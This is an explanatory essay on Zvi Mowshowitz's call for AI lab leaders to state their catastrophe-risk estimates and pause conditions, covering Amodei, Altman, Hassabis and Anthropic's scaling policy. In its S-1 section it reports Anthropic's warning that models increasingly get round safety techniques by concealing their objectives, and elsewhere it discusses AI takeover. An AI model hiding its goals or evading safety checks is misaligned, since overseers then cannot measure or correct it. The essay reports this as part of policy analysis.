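# Zvi Mowshowitz's case that AI labs should state their risk estimates and say what would change their actions

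## What Mowshowitz asks of AI labs

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence weekly in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, where he comments at length on what the heads of AI companies say in public. He often complains that leaders of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), have said their technology might kill everyone but keep building it. He wants them to state this risk plainly, say how likely they think it is, and say what would make them slow down or stop. He has made this case piecemeal between 2024 and 2026, in interviews and in posts about other people's essays, and he presses some parts of it much harder than others.

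The risk estimate is usually called p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Definitions and time spans vary from speaker to speaker. The number need not come from any calculation, but Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, notes that most people know probabilities from rain forecasts and surgery odds, and so assume that an expert who says "20%" used a well-understood procedure. People now use the term outside specialist forums. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called it "suddenly mainstream" and cited Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put his own figure above 10%.

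### The writer and his method

Before he wrote about AI, Mowshowitz worked as a trader and professionally played the card game Magic: The Gathering. According to YesPress' *Zvi Mowshowitz*, a short online profile, he ranks around fifteenth in career prize money, entered the game's Hall of Fame in 2007, and has more than 33,000 newsletter subscribers. The weekly issues are long. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026), from late November, has 31 headed sections, including one for people who worry about AI killing everyone and another for people who worry less. In that issue, he describes himself as a curator whose advice people seek both privately and publicly, and says donors trust him to direct large sums of money.

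In his longer posts, Mowshowitz goes through a single public statement, quoting each passage and giving his verdict on it. His *On The Adolescence of Technology*, from early 2026, does this with *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz opens by saying that the essay was good in many respects and slightly raised his opinion of Anthropic, but a few lines later he accuses Amodei of caricaturing people who are more worried than Amodei is. He responds "Yes. Well said." to Amodei's argument against selling advanced chips to the Chinese Communist Party. When Amodei warns against "doomerism", Mowshowitz calls his account dumb, unhelpful and false.

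Mowshowitz often gives mixed verdicts like this. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he allows that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". His demands can be hard to identify because he mostly states them as objections to particular sentences and leaves readers to work out the general rule.

### Plain words

Amodei's essay sorts the dangers of powerful AI into five kinds. It puts the possibility that AI systems might turn against the people who built them under "autonomy risks". Mowshowitz thinks this label "sounds very nice and civilized", though it stands for AI taking over and everybody dying. He calls "this failure to be blunt" a major weakness. Many listeners would prefer not to hear the message, and a soft phrase makes it easy to ignore.

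Amodei is cautious because he thinks earlier warnings sounded like religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which produced a backlash against the whole subject. Mowshowitz attributes the backlash mainly to a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, helped by the fact that every year without a disaster makes the warnings look overblown. He grants that the worried side made mistakes, including the open letter calling for a pause, which he opposed when it came out, and several proposed laws whose computing thresholds he thought were too low. The two men disagree about whether blunt language loses more listeners than it wins, which is an empirical question. Mowshowitz offers no data on it, only the remark that past some point restraint means nobody hears you.

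Mowshowitz held this principle before his quarrel with Amodei. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents, and the biggest AI updates*, a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he defended the protest group Pause AI, which he had not joined, and said the world is better when people "say what they believe loudly and clearly". He was talking about activists, who risk rather little by speaking, but he recognises that executives risk more. Commenting on the essay's passage about the ties between AI companies and government, he wrote that Amodei is severely limited in what he can say out loud.

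### How likely

Mowshowitz asks for less on likelihood than one might expect, and mostly looks at the choice of verbs. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could" be as little as one to two years away, and Mowshowitz pointed out that this was not "probably will be". He worried that Amodei had been less careful in other settings, and that people would remember a foolish prediction if 2027 ended without powerful AI. He treated the danger the same way, writing that Amodei had made the "extremely modest and obvious claim" that things could get out of control, not that they would or probably would.

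Mowshowitz did not ask for a figure. Amodei's essay disclaims any intention to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", and Mowshowitz wrote that the two of them mostly agree on uncertainty. A critic who wanted a percentage from every chief executive would surely have objected to the disclaimer. Mowshowitz's one real reservation was about the suggestion that the risks might never appear. He answered that the timing is uncertain but that the dangers will be there if AI becomes advanced enough, and he hoped people would deal with them.

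Mowshowitz explicitly asks lab leaders to use language that matches what they believe, and to use the same language in every venue. Asking them for an exact percentage (Amodei has elsewhere offered 25%) is a reasonable extension of that request, since Mowshowitz often gives percentages himself.

### What would change the plan

He is much more insistent about action. In his essay, Amodei calls stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, but sees a path to "a slight moderation". Mowshowitz objected that Amodei does not even discuss building the capacity to slow down or step in if the situation called for it. He guessed that Amodei cannot be seen talking about this, which would make his silence poor evidence of what he thinks. That reading is generous, but it leaves outsiders with no way to learn under what circumstances Anthropic would want a slowdown.

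In the same post, Mowshowitz quotes with approval a comparison by Harlan Stewart, a critic of the labs, of two positions on the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic held that one should act as if the situation might be close to the worst case unless there was enough evidence that it was not. In the 2026 essay, Amodei says that much more significant action may eventually be warranted, but only on stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger than exists today. The default has changed from caution until there is proof of safety to continuing until there is proof of danger. Mowshowitz calls this a key change and not one for the better. Neither he nor Stewart says in that exchange what evidence should be enough.

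Two terms make the demand more precise. A crux is a belief that would change a person's decision if it proved false. A conditional commitment is a public promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met, such as pausing if named rivals verifiably pause. Amodei has come close to offering both. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely and quotes him as adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But in that statement Amodei does not specify what finding would change his mind, how sure he would have to be, or who besides him could tell that the condition had been met.

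Mowshowitz argued for settling such things early in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents, and the biggest AI updates*. Wiblin had suggested that by the time society was ready to enforce a pause, it would also be ready for cheaper and better-targeted measures. Mowshowitz replied that nobody gets to design tailored plans in a crisis. He said governments use blunt tools that already exist, as they do with fiscal stimulus, so somebody has to build those tools beforehand. He wanted a "pause button" to exist even if nobody meant to press it soon.

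By December 2026 the request had become more practical. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) opened by asking which concrete steps a lab must take to limit the speed of development, and which it is taking now. Two days later, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that most labs have no stated plan for superintelligence beyond the hope that people and wiser AIs will work something out together. Every alternative he knows of to letting AIs take charge looks at least as doomed, except not building superintelligence.

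### His own numbers

Does he do what he asks of others? On plain words and likelihood, yes. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!*, asked him for his p(doom) in early 2026, and he said about 70%, the same as at his previous appearance. He gives the figure to one digit and declines to be more precise. (YesPress has him at 60 to 70%.)

He also told Labenz which developments had affected his estimate. He was encouraged by Anthropic's way of training its model Claude, which aims at good character more than at a set of rules. Mowshowitz thinks this might produce an AI that wants to become better and would pass that wish on to its successors, whereas a model that only copied its rules forward would drift a little further from the original with each copy. He also said that safer models had turned out to be more useful, so making AI safe had not brought the expected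 loss of usefulness. The speed of development and the US government's conflict with Anthropic made him less hopeful, and he judged that the good and bad developments cancelled out.

Mowshowitz also put the chance that Amodei's "powerful AI" would arrive by the end of 2027 at between 1% and 10%. The term means, roughly, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work on its own for indefinite periods. Mowshowitz made this estimate early in the year, before the run of AI results in mathematics that he was reporting by November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

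*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is the clearest account of what he thinks follows from the risk. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised a strategy he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", under which labs and their employees should quit building superintelligence whatever their rivals do. Mowshowitz starts from the presumption that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should maybe stop, and that they need "a damn good reason" to carry on. This presumption applies to someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10% as well as to someone whose estimate is 70%.

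One section heading in the post goes further and calls such work "deontologically evil", meaning wrong as an act and not only because of its results. But Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, and much of his reply is about consequences, so the leaders' numbers matter to his argument. He concedes that he is highly uncertain how hard it would be to make superintelligence safe without a pause. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best plan and probably won't happen. He accepts that SURA, if fully carried out, would hurt humanity's chances if the race went on anyway, although he expects reasonable versions of it to help on balance. He had also told The Cognitive Revolution that if somebody is going to attempt superintelligence, the odds are substantially better with Anthropic doing it. A single figure of 70% leaves out these judgments about how one lab's actions change the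 risk.

### Why one number does not settle the decision

In an invented example, with figures that are not Mowshowitz's, two lab leaders both publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Each also has a private view about what would happen if their lab stopped.

| | Lab continues | Lab stops alone, rivals go on | All labs stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who expects careless rivals to take over | 25% | 27% | 10% |
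| Leader who expects the race to lose pace | 25% | 20% | 10% |

For the leader who fears careless rivals, stopping alone adds 2 points of risk and delays any benefits of the technology, so continuing is better. A joint stop would remove 15 points, so this leader should strongly want one unless the delay would do more harm than that. For the leader who expects the race to slow down, stopping alone removes 5 points and may well be right, depending on how much harm the delay does. Both leaders were truthful when they said 25%, but no one could tell from that figure which policy either should follow.

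The table also treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, but a stop by one lab might lead others to stop. If the leader who fears careless rivals assigns a probability *q* to all of them following, the risk after stopping is 10*q* + 27(1 − *q*), or 27 − 17*q*, in percentage points. It drops below 25 once *q* is greater than 2/17, about 12%. If this leader counts the delay itself as equal to 3 points of risk, *q* has to exceed 5/17, about 29%. The crux is then how likely competitors are to copy a pause, rather than how dangerous AI is, and a p(doom) alone gives no information about that. A leader who wanted to be understood would give all three estimates and say how likely rivals would have to be to follow for stopping alone to be worthwhile.

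A pause that the lab can reverse changes the calculation again. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which one lab stops its capabilities work, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes training if no other lab follows. If a failed attempt left the risk at 26% rather than 27%, a 1-in-16 chance of being followed would be enough to justify trying, leaving aside any harm from delay.

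Irving also doubts that it is always easier to get a company to agree to pause if others do than to get it to pause outright. A company that makes a conditional promise must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. A threshold such as "a 12% chance that the others follow" has this problem, since nobody outside the lab can check it. A promise tied to something visible, such as a named rival halting its training runs under inspection, would be cruder but much harder to evade.

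## What Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have said about the risk

In May 2023 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Since then, Amodei has given a percentage for the risk, Altman has called the odds very low, and Hassabis has said only that they are above zero. Of the three, Mowshowitz has written most about Amodei, who has said the most about the risk.

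### Amodei's 25%

Amodei's best-known figure dates from September 2025, when an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI*, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He also said he hated the term "p(doom)". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for outcomes in between, so he probably wasn't dividing up the possibilities very carefully.

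The interviewer asked about AI destroying humanity, but Amodei's 25% chance of things going really badly also covers outcomes such as a dictator using AI to rule permanently or terrorists releasing an engineered plague. He did not say how much of the 25% belongs to each outcome, or by what year. He had been a little more specific on Logan Bartlett's podcast in 2023, where he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. That range included failures of the AI itself, misuse by people, organisations and states, and conflicts that AI might provoke. Reporters have since left out this breadth. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives 10% to 25% as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity.

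The breakdown of Amodei's 25% estimate matters for policy. If 20 of the 25 points come from AI systems taking over, a race to build them is dangerous whoever wins. If 20 come from a hostile dictatorship getting there first, slowing down at home could make things worse. Outsiders cannot tell from the total which of these Amodei believes.

### The reply to *The Adolescence of Technology*

In early 2026, Amodei set out his worries at much greater length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time without a numerical estimate. He describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in a data centre in about 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and act ten times as fast as humans.

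Mowshowitz thought this would work well on its likely reader, who knows the basics, has not thought hard about them and will listen because of who is talking. He thought Amodei was right to quickly dismiss the idea that such an AI could not take over if it tried. He also called the written constitution behind Claude's character training the best approach currently available, though he does not expect it to be enough.

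But Mowshowitz thought Amodei misrepresented the pessimists. Amodei wrote that their case assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused" on a single narrow goal, whereas real models are psychologically complicated. Mowshowitz called this a clear strawman and quoted a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists, who said that writers describe an AI with one goal only because the mechanics are easier to follow, and that an AI with a hundred goals would be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz added that power helps with almost any goal or mixture of goals. This disagreement matters for judging the size of the risk, because the messy personalities of today's models offer much reassurance only if the danger depends on single-mindedness.

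Mowshowitz also complained that Amodei considers what the country of geniuses might do to the world over a period of years as if its abilities would stay roughly the same. Mowshowitz thinks the geniuses would obviously work on better AI, which would then improve itself further, and that society would be past the point of no return while it was still adjusting to the original country. As with the label "autonomy risks", he thinks Amodei makes the danger look smaller than Amodei's own premises imply.

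Amodei proposes four defences against AI takeover:

- training models to have a stable and good character
- interpretability, which means looking inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does
- monitoring models in use and publishing the problems
- coordination across the industry, backed by law

Mowshowitz thinks these measures are useful but would not solve the problem. Anthropic wants to begin with transparency rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Mowshowitz calls that a fine place to start and asks where Anthropic would go next. Amodei wants governments to intervene as "surgically" as possible. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but he recalls Anthropic using the same argument against SB 1047, an earlier California bill that he considered remarkably surgical.

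Mowshowitz's sarcastic summary was that it was a shame nobody could do anything about these problems "that would cost us anything". Taken literally, that is unfair, because Anthropic pays to run filters that block answers about biological weapons, and Amodei worries that rivals will save money by dropping theirs. Anthropic's co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The complaint is much stronger if it is about speed, since none of these measures would delay the training of Anthropic's next model.

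### Why Anthropic does not buy more computing power

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% confident the country of geniuses would exist within ten years. He also had a hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take only one to three. Patel pointed out that such a country would be worth trillions of dollars, and asked why Anthropic was being more cautious than its competitors about buying computing power.

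Amodei answered that revenue would lag behind the technology. Customers might take another year, or at a stretch five, to start paying trillions for the geniuses, and Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic began 2026 with annualised revenue of about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold each year. On that trend, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A company that trusted the trend would order $1 trillion a year of computing power to match. If revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. With fivefold annual growth, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of what it had committed to spend. Anthropic therefore buys enough computing power to support revenue in the hundreds of billions and accepts that it may be unable to serve all its customers.

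Mowshowitz went through the interview point by point and agreed that a company growing that fast fails if it overextends. But he thought Amodei had exaggerated the danger, since a company with too much computing power can resell it and fails only if the price has dropped. He concluded that Anthropic was either not confident enough to bet everything or unable to, because lenders and investors might refuse. Amodei seemed to him to be overconfident about the dates, and to express more confidence than he acted on in his business decisions.

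Anthropic's purchases are weak evidence that Amodei does not mean what he says. Somebody who sincerely held his beliefs might well buy what Anthropic bought, because nobody should risk a company on a 50/50 hunch about timing. The purchases would be hard to explain only if he were nearly certain of both the date and the revenue.

His reasoning is harder to reconcile with his p(doom). Amodei turns down a bet that would ruin Anthropic if his forecast were a year off, yet he keeps developing a technology that he thinks has a 25% chance of going really badly for everyone. To defend both choices, he has to argue that holding back can save Anthropic from bankruptcy but cannot remove the danger to the world, because its rivals would continue. His decision, like those of the two invented lab leaders, depends on what competitors would do.

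Mowshowitz noticed that in the interview with Patel, Amodei played down catastrophic risk, even relative to other risks, and that there was almost no talk of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Some of that was due to Patel's choice of questions. But Mowshowitz thought Amodei avoids the hardest subjects on purpose, because any plan that might work involves trade-offs that would look terrible when quoted out of context. He called this a reasonable position, but warned that the trade-offs get worse the longer one waits.

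### Altman and Hassabis

Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him in July 2026 for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity, he called the odds "very low" and refused to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He said that anyone who could name an exact figure must be better than he was at statistics or at predicting the future.

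In September, after two Anthropic researchers issued public warnings, Altman sounded more alarmed. He told Fortune's editor-in-chief that even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable, though he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026). He also said that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop development (Shontell, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, 2026). He gave safety as a reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026.

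This is about half of a conditional commitment. Altman has named a level of risk he would not accept and an action he would be willing to take, but if nobody can estimate the risk, there is no way to tell when it has reached that level. "Very low" is also an estimate, but it is too vague to be proved wrong. Amodei's range starts at the figure Altman finds unacceptable. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Amodei includes disasters short of extinction and sets no deadline, but an OpenAI employee could fairly ask Altman which part of Amodei's estimate he thinks is mistaken.

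Amodei ended his essay by calling on those closest to the technology to tell the truth about humanity's situation. In his reply, Mowshowitz agreed and contrasted that call with Altman's writings, which he described as being about "cool ideas and raising revenue". He wrote the reply months before Altman's remarks in September.

Hassabis said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025 that he has no p(doom) figure because giving one would imply a precision that nobody has. He thinks the risk is definitely above zero and probably not negligible, which could describe an estimate of 2% or 40%.

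Mowshowitz says little about Hassabis's views on risk, though he does write about Google. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) mocks the company for announcing its Gemini 4 Carbon model before people could use it, and mentions his own review of the safety documents for its predecessor, Argon. Hassabis writes no long essays about the danger, so Mowshowitz has little to criticize. Amodei gets much more criticism because he is more open about his views.

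### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus (S-1) for its share offering, a document in which companies warn investors about what could go wrong. Nolan reports that the warnings took up about 94 of roughly 300 pages and included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern Anthropic said some of its own people share. Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly carry out its safety research. It said the models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the warnings at nearly 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and called the document "unusually candid".

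Mowshowitz (2026) begins his list of takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by saying that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as prosaic. He thinks Anthropic wanted to keep its grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The next day, he again mentioned the gap between Anthropic's messaging to investors and its other rhetoric as one of the things he had learned from the filing.

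The reporters compared Anthropic's warnings with those of other companies that sell shares, while Mowshowitz compared them with what Anthropic says elsewhere, so both can be right. The length of the warnings is poor evidence of candour, because it is harder to sue a company over a loss it warned about, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. The warning that AI "could" pose existential risks is also vague, since it fits a chance of one in a thousand as well as the one in four that Amodei has mentioned on stage. But Anthropic bluntly admits that it may get worse at measuring alignment, which counts against Mowshowitz's charge that it presents the subject as routine.

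Investors could learn more about Anthropic's intentions from its business plan. As Mowshowitz reads it, its core is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company will admit outside evaluators, but it will slow down only if the whole industry does. That is closer to a stated condition than anything in the warnings Nolan and Mills quote.

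### The case against giving a number

Altman and Hassabis both refuse to give a figure because they do not think anyone can calculate one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in a 2024 essay. Insurers get probabilities from past accidents, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, and AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement. People have reason to trust a forecaster's judgement when the forecaster has a good record, but nobody can build up a record of predicting extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

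In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this came true at Anthropic and some other places. Mowshowitz judged it wrong, but less wrong than the predictions of people who had expected little to change. Although they disagree about the result, they can compare the forecast with what happened. A p(doom) is harder to check, because a good outcome over the next few decades wouldn't show that an estimate of 25% was worse than one of 1%.

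Mowshowitz's demand avoids part of this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with how governments use these numbers, whereas he wants to know what AI developers believe, because they are already acting on those beliefs. Even a bad estimate is worth hearing if someone is using it to decide whether to train the next model. A lab can also tie its conditions to visible events, such as catching a model hiding its goals. But somebody still has to decide which events are serious enough to stop for, and that takes the same kind of unproven judgement. Publishing the conditions lets outsiders challenge that judgement but doesn't make it reliable.

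Yudkowsky also dislikes the exchange of p(doom) figures, although he is far more pessimistic than any of the three leaders. He wants people to name the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. This would be awkward for Amodei, who recommends several policies but warns that the world will have to step up its efforts. Mowshowitz raises a similar question in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where he writes that opinions of the company depend on what people think would be sufficient. In his view, Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but its methods can solve them, and things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

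Stated conditions do not fully answer Yudkowsky. A lab that promises to pause if its rivals pause has told the public what it would do, but not whether a pause of that kind would be enough. Every company could keep its promises and the combined effect could still fall short. (Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has a separate argument against making such commitments binding at all.)

A single figure also leaves out what the speaker expects other people to do. Suppose someone puts the risk at 60% if governments do nothing and 10% if they regulate well, and thinks there is a 70% chance that they will regulate well. The overall figure is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60%, or 25%. Someone who thinks regulation makes no difference might also say 25%, but would have no reason to campaign for it.

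Mowshowitz's demand holds up better against this objection than against the others. He already thinks about the risk this way, since he wrote in his reply to Amodei that if AI does not get out of control, it will be "because we acted wisely and stopped it". A leader who fully met the demand would in effect give separate estimates for separate courses of action, whereas Amodei's 25%, Altman's "very low" and Hassabis's "above zero" each combine them into one answer.

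## Anthropic's scaling policy and the conditions for a pause

Anthropic was the first AI company to write down in advance which developments would make it stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is still the fullest attempt by a frontier lab to tie its actions to danger. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Mowshowitz called this a broken promise in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of 1 April, and went through the new text two days later in a sequel subtitled "Dive Into The Details".

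### How the first two versions worked

The 2023 version of the policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the safeguards a model would need according to what it could do. Anthropic tested its models as they improved. If a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company had to pause scaling, delay the model's release, or both. Anthropic had to judge where to set the levels, but it could apply this rule without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

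Version 2, from October 2024, split the rule into "Capability Thresholds" and "Required Safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If testing could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it. The model would then need ASL-3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop criminals, though not states, from stealing the model.

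Another threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold. It added that crossing it was getting difficult to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in version 3 of the policy. Its staff had been discussing such a change since January 2025, so the timing is only weak evidence that the company was dodging the test.

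Both early versions contained an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 made it much broader in clause 7.1.7 (in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund). If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It reasoned that doing so would add only a little to the existing danger. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

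The promise to pause was therefore always conditional, but a rival had to cross the line first.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. These recommendations now include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, which version 2 required at its highest threshold.

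Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, the official who oversees the policy, and the channel for staff to report violations anonymously. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that the company calls "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models that only its own staff use. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals pose the same danger anyway, the report must describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, must also approve the report.

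According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and might lower it if rivals did not follow. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it only if others raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Harlan Stewart noticed the same reversal of the burden of proof in Amodei's essay.

Some promises to delay survive in an appendix about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic says it will do |
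|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Delay until it at least matches their protection |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
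| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment |

Mowshowitz noticed that the appendix omits the situation in the last row, which he considers the most likely of all. He assumes Anthropic would proceed as long as it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better than the competitor's.

"Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), from Anthropic, gives an example. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress, a 100% speed-up, means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Mowshowitz wanted a threshold between the models of early 2026 and this point, which he described as roughly where "the singularity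 starts". He cited two AI models' estimates of the speed-up available at the time, 9% from Claude Opus 4.6 and 30% from GPT-5.4 Pro, and thought the true figure was higher.

### Breaking a promise in the open

Mowshowitz thinks that a company whose promise depends on what others do should say so from the start. He grants that the old policy had an exception, but he says it read like a provision for emergencies, not a sign that Anthropic would hold back only if everyone relevant agreed to do the same. He also thinks that an openly conditional promise would have given rivals more reason to join. This is plausible for a rival that would prefer a slower race, because it could get one only by stopping too, but such a promise would not persuade a rival that wants to win. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3, believes that some companies close behind the frontier would treat any pause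 by Anthropic as an opportunity.

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change. If it was not going to keep its promise, he would much rather know in advance than discover that it had quietly edited the policy just before releasing a model. He does not argue that Anthropic should pause simply because it once said it would, and he says that essentially nobody does. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and wants Anthropic to stop scaling, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. Both men still think that someone who breaks a promise should face consequences, even if the reason was good.

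Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He points to an old exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. Hubinger now says he meant that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic could never move them. The text partly supports him, since Anthropic always reserved the right to revise it. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3 an improvement, concedes that much of the original text and many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. His concession is better evidence than Habryka's recollections because he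 is defending the new policy.

Ruben Bloom, a critic of the policy quoted in the same post, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, the RSP became the new reason to trust it. Mowshowitz had the same impression, and he says Anthropic must have known that people were making major life decisions based on it. He now expects more from a stand that a lab takes today, such as Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War in early 2026, than from one it promises to take later.

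### Saying that nobody wants to slow down

Anthropic justified the new policy partly by citing the lack of political support for slowing AI. Mowshowitz objects that a company can make this argument only if it has been calling for a slowdown itself, explaining why, and protesting loudly when it has to change its plans. He says Anthropic's leaders had done little of this for years. He quotes a commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, who told Karnofsky that developers are partly responsible for political will, and that Amodei had repeatedly disparaged the idea of a pause in his essays.

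Williams and Freund, who are much friendlier to version 3, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that if being careful alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage, then by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for strict regulation than it is. They recognize that the political environment makes this difficult.

Anthropic went some way towards meeting the complaint in June. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported that the company wanted developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. It also warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire. This is close to the pause button that Mowshowitz had asked for in 2024. But it came more than three months after Anthropic had cited the lack of support, and it asked for the means of slowing down without saying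 that anyone should use them yet. (Amodei's essays on pacing the frontier went further later in the year.)

### The case against binding rules

Karnofsky argues that a rigid rule helps only if the people who wrote it predicted events well enough to choose the right one, and otherwise gets in the way of doing the right thing later. His main example is security. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed thieves once they reached the higher thresholds, which its leaders thought might happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, and he did not think stopping would make the world safer if the other labs continued.

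He also says that the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's assessments. Everybody knew how much declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would hurt the company, so Anthropic was under enormous pressure to find that it had not. He does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. Any conditional commitment has this problem if the company that a pause would hurt also decides whether the condition is met.

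A third difficulty is that the evidence can stay ambiguous for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, even after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a lab that paused on such ambiguous evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, and people would be less likely to believe it when the danger was clear.

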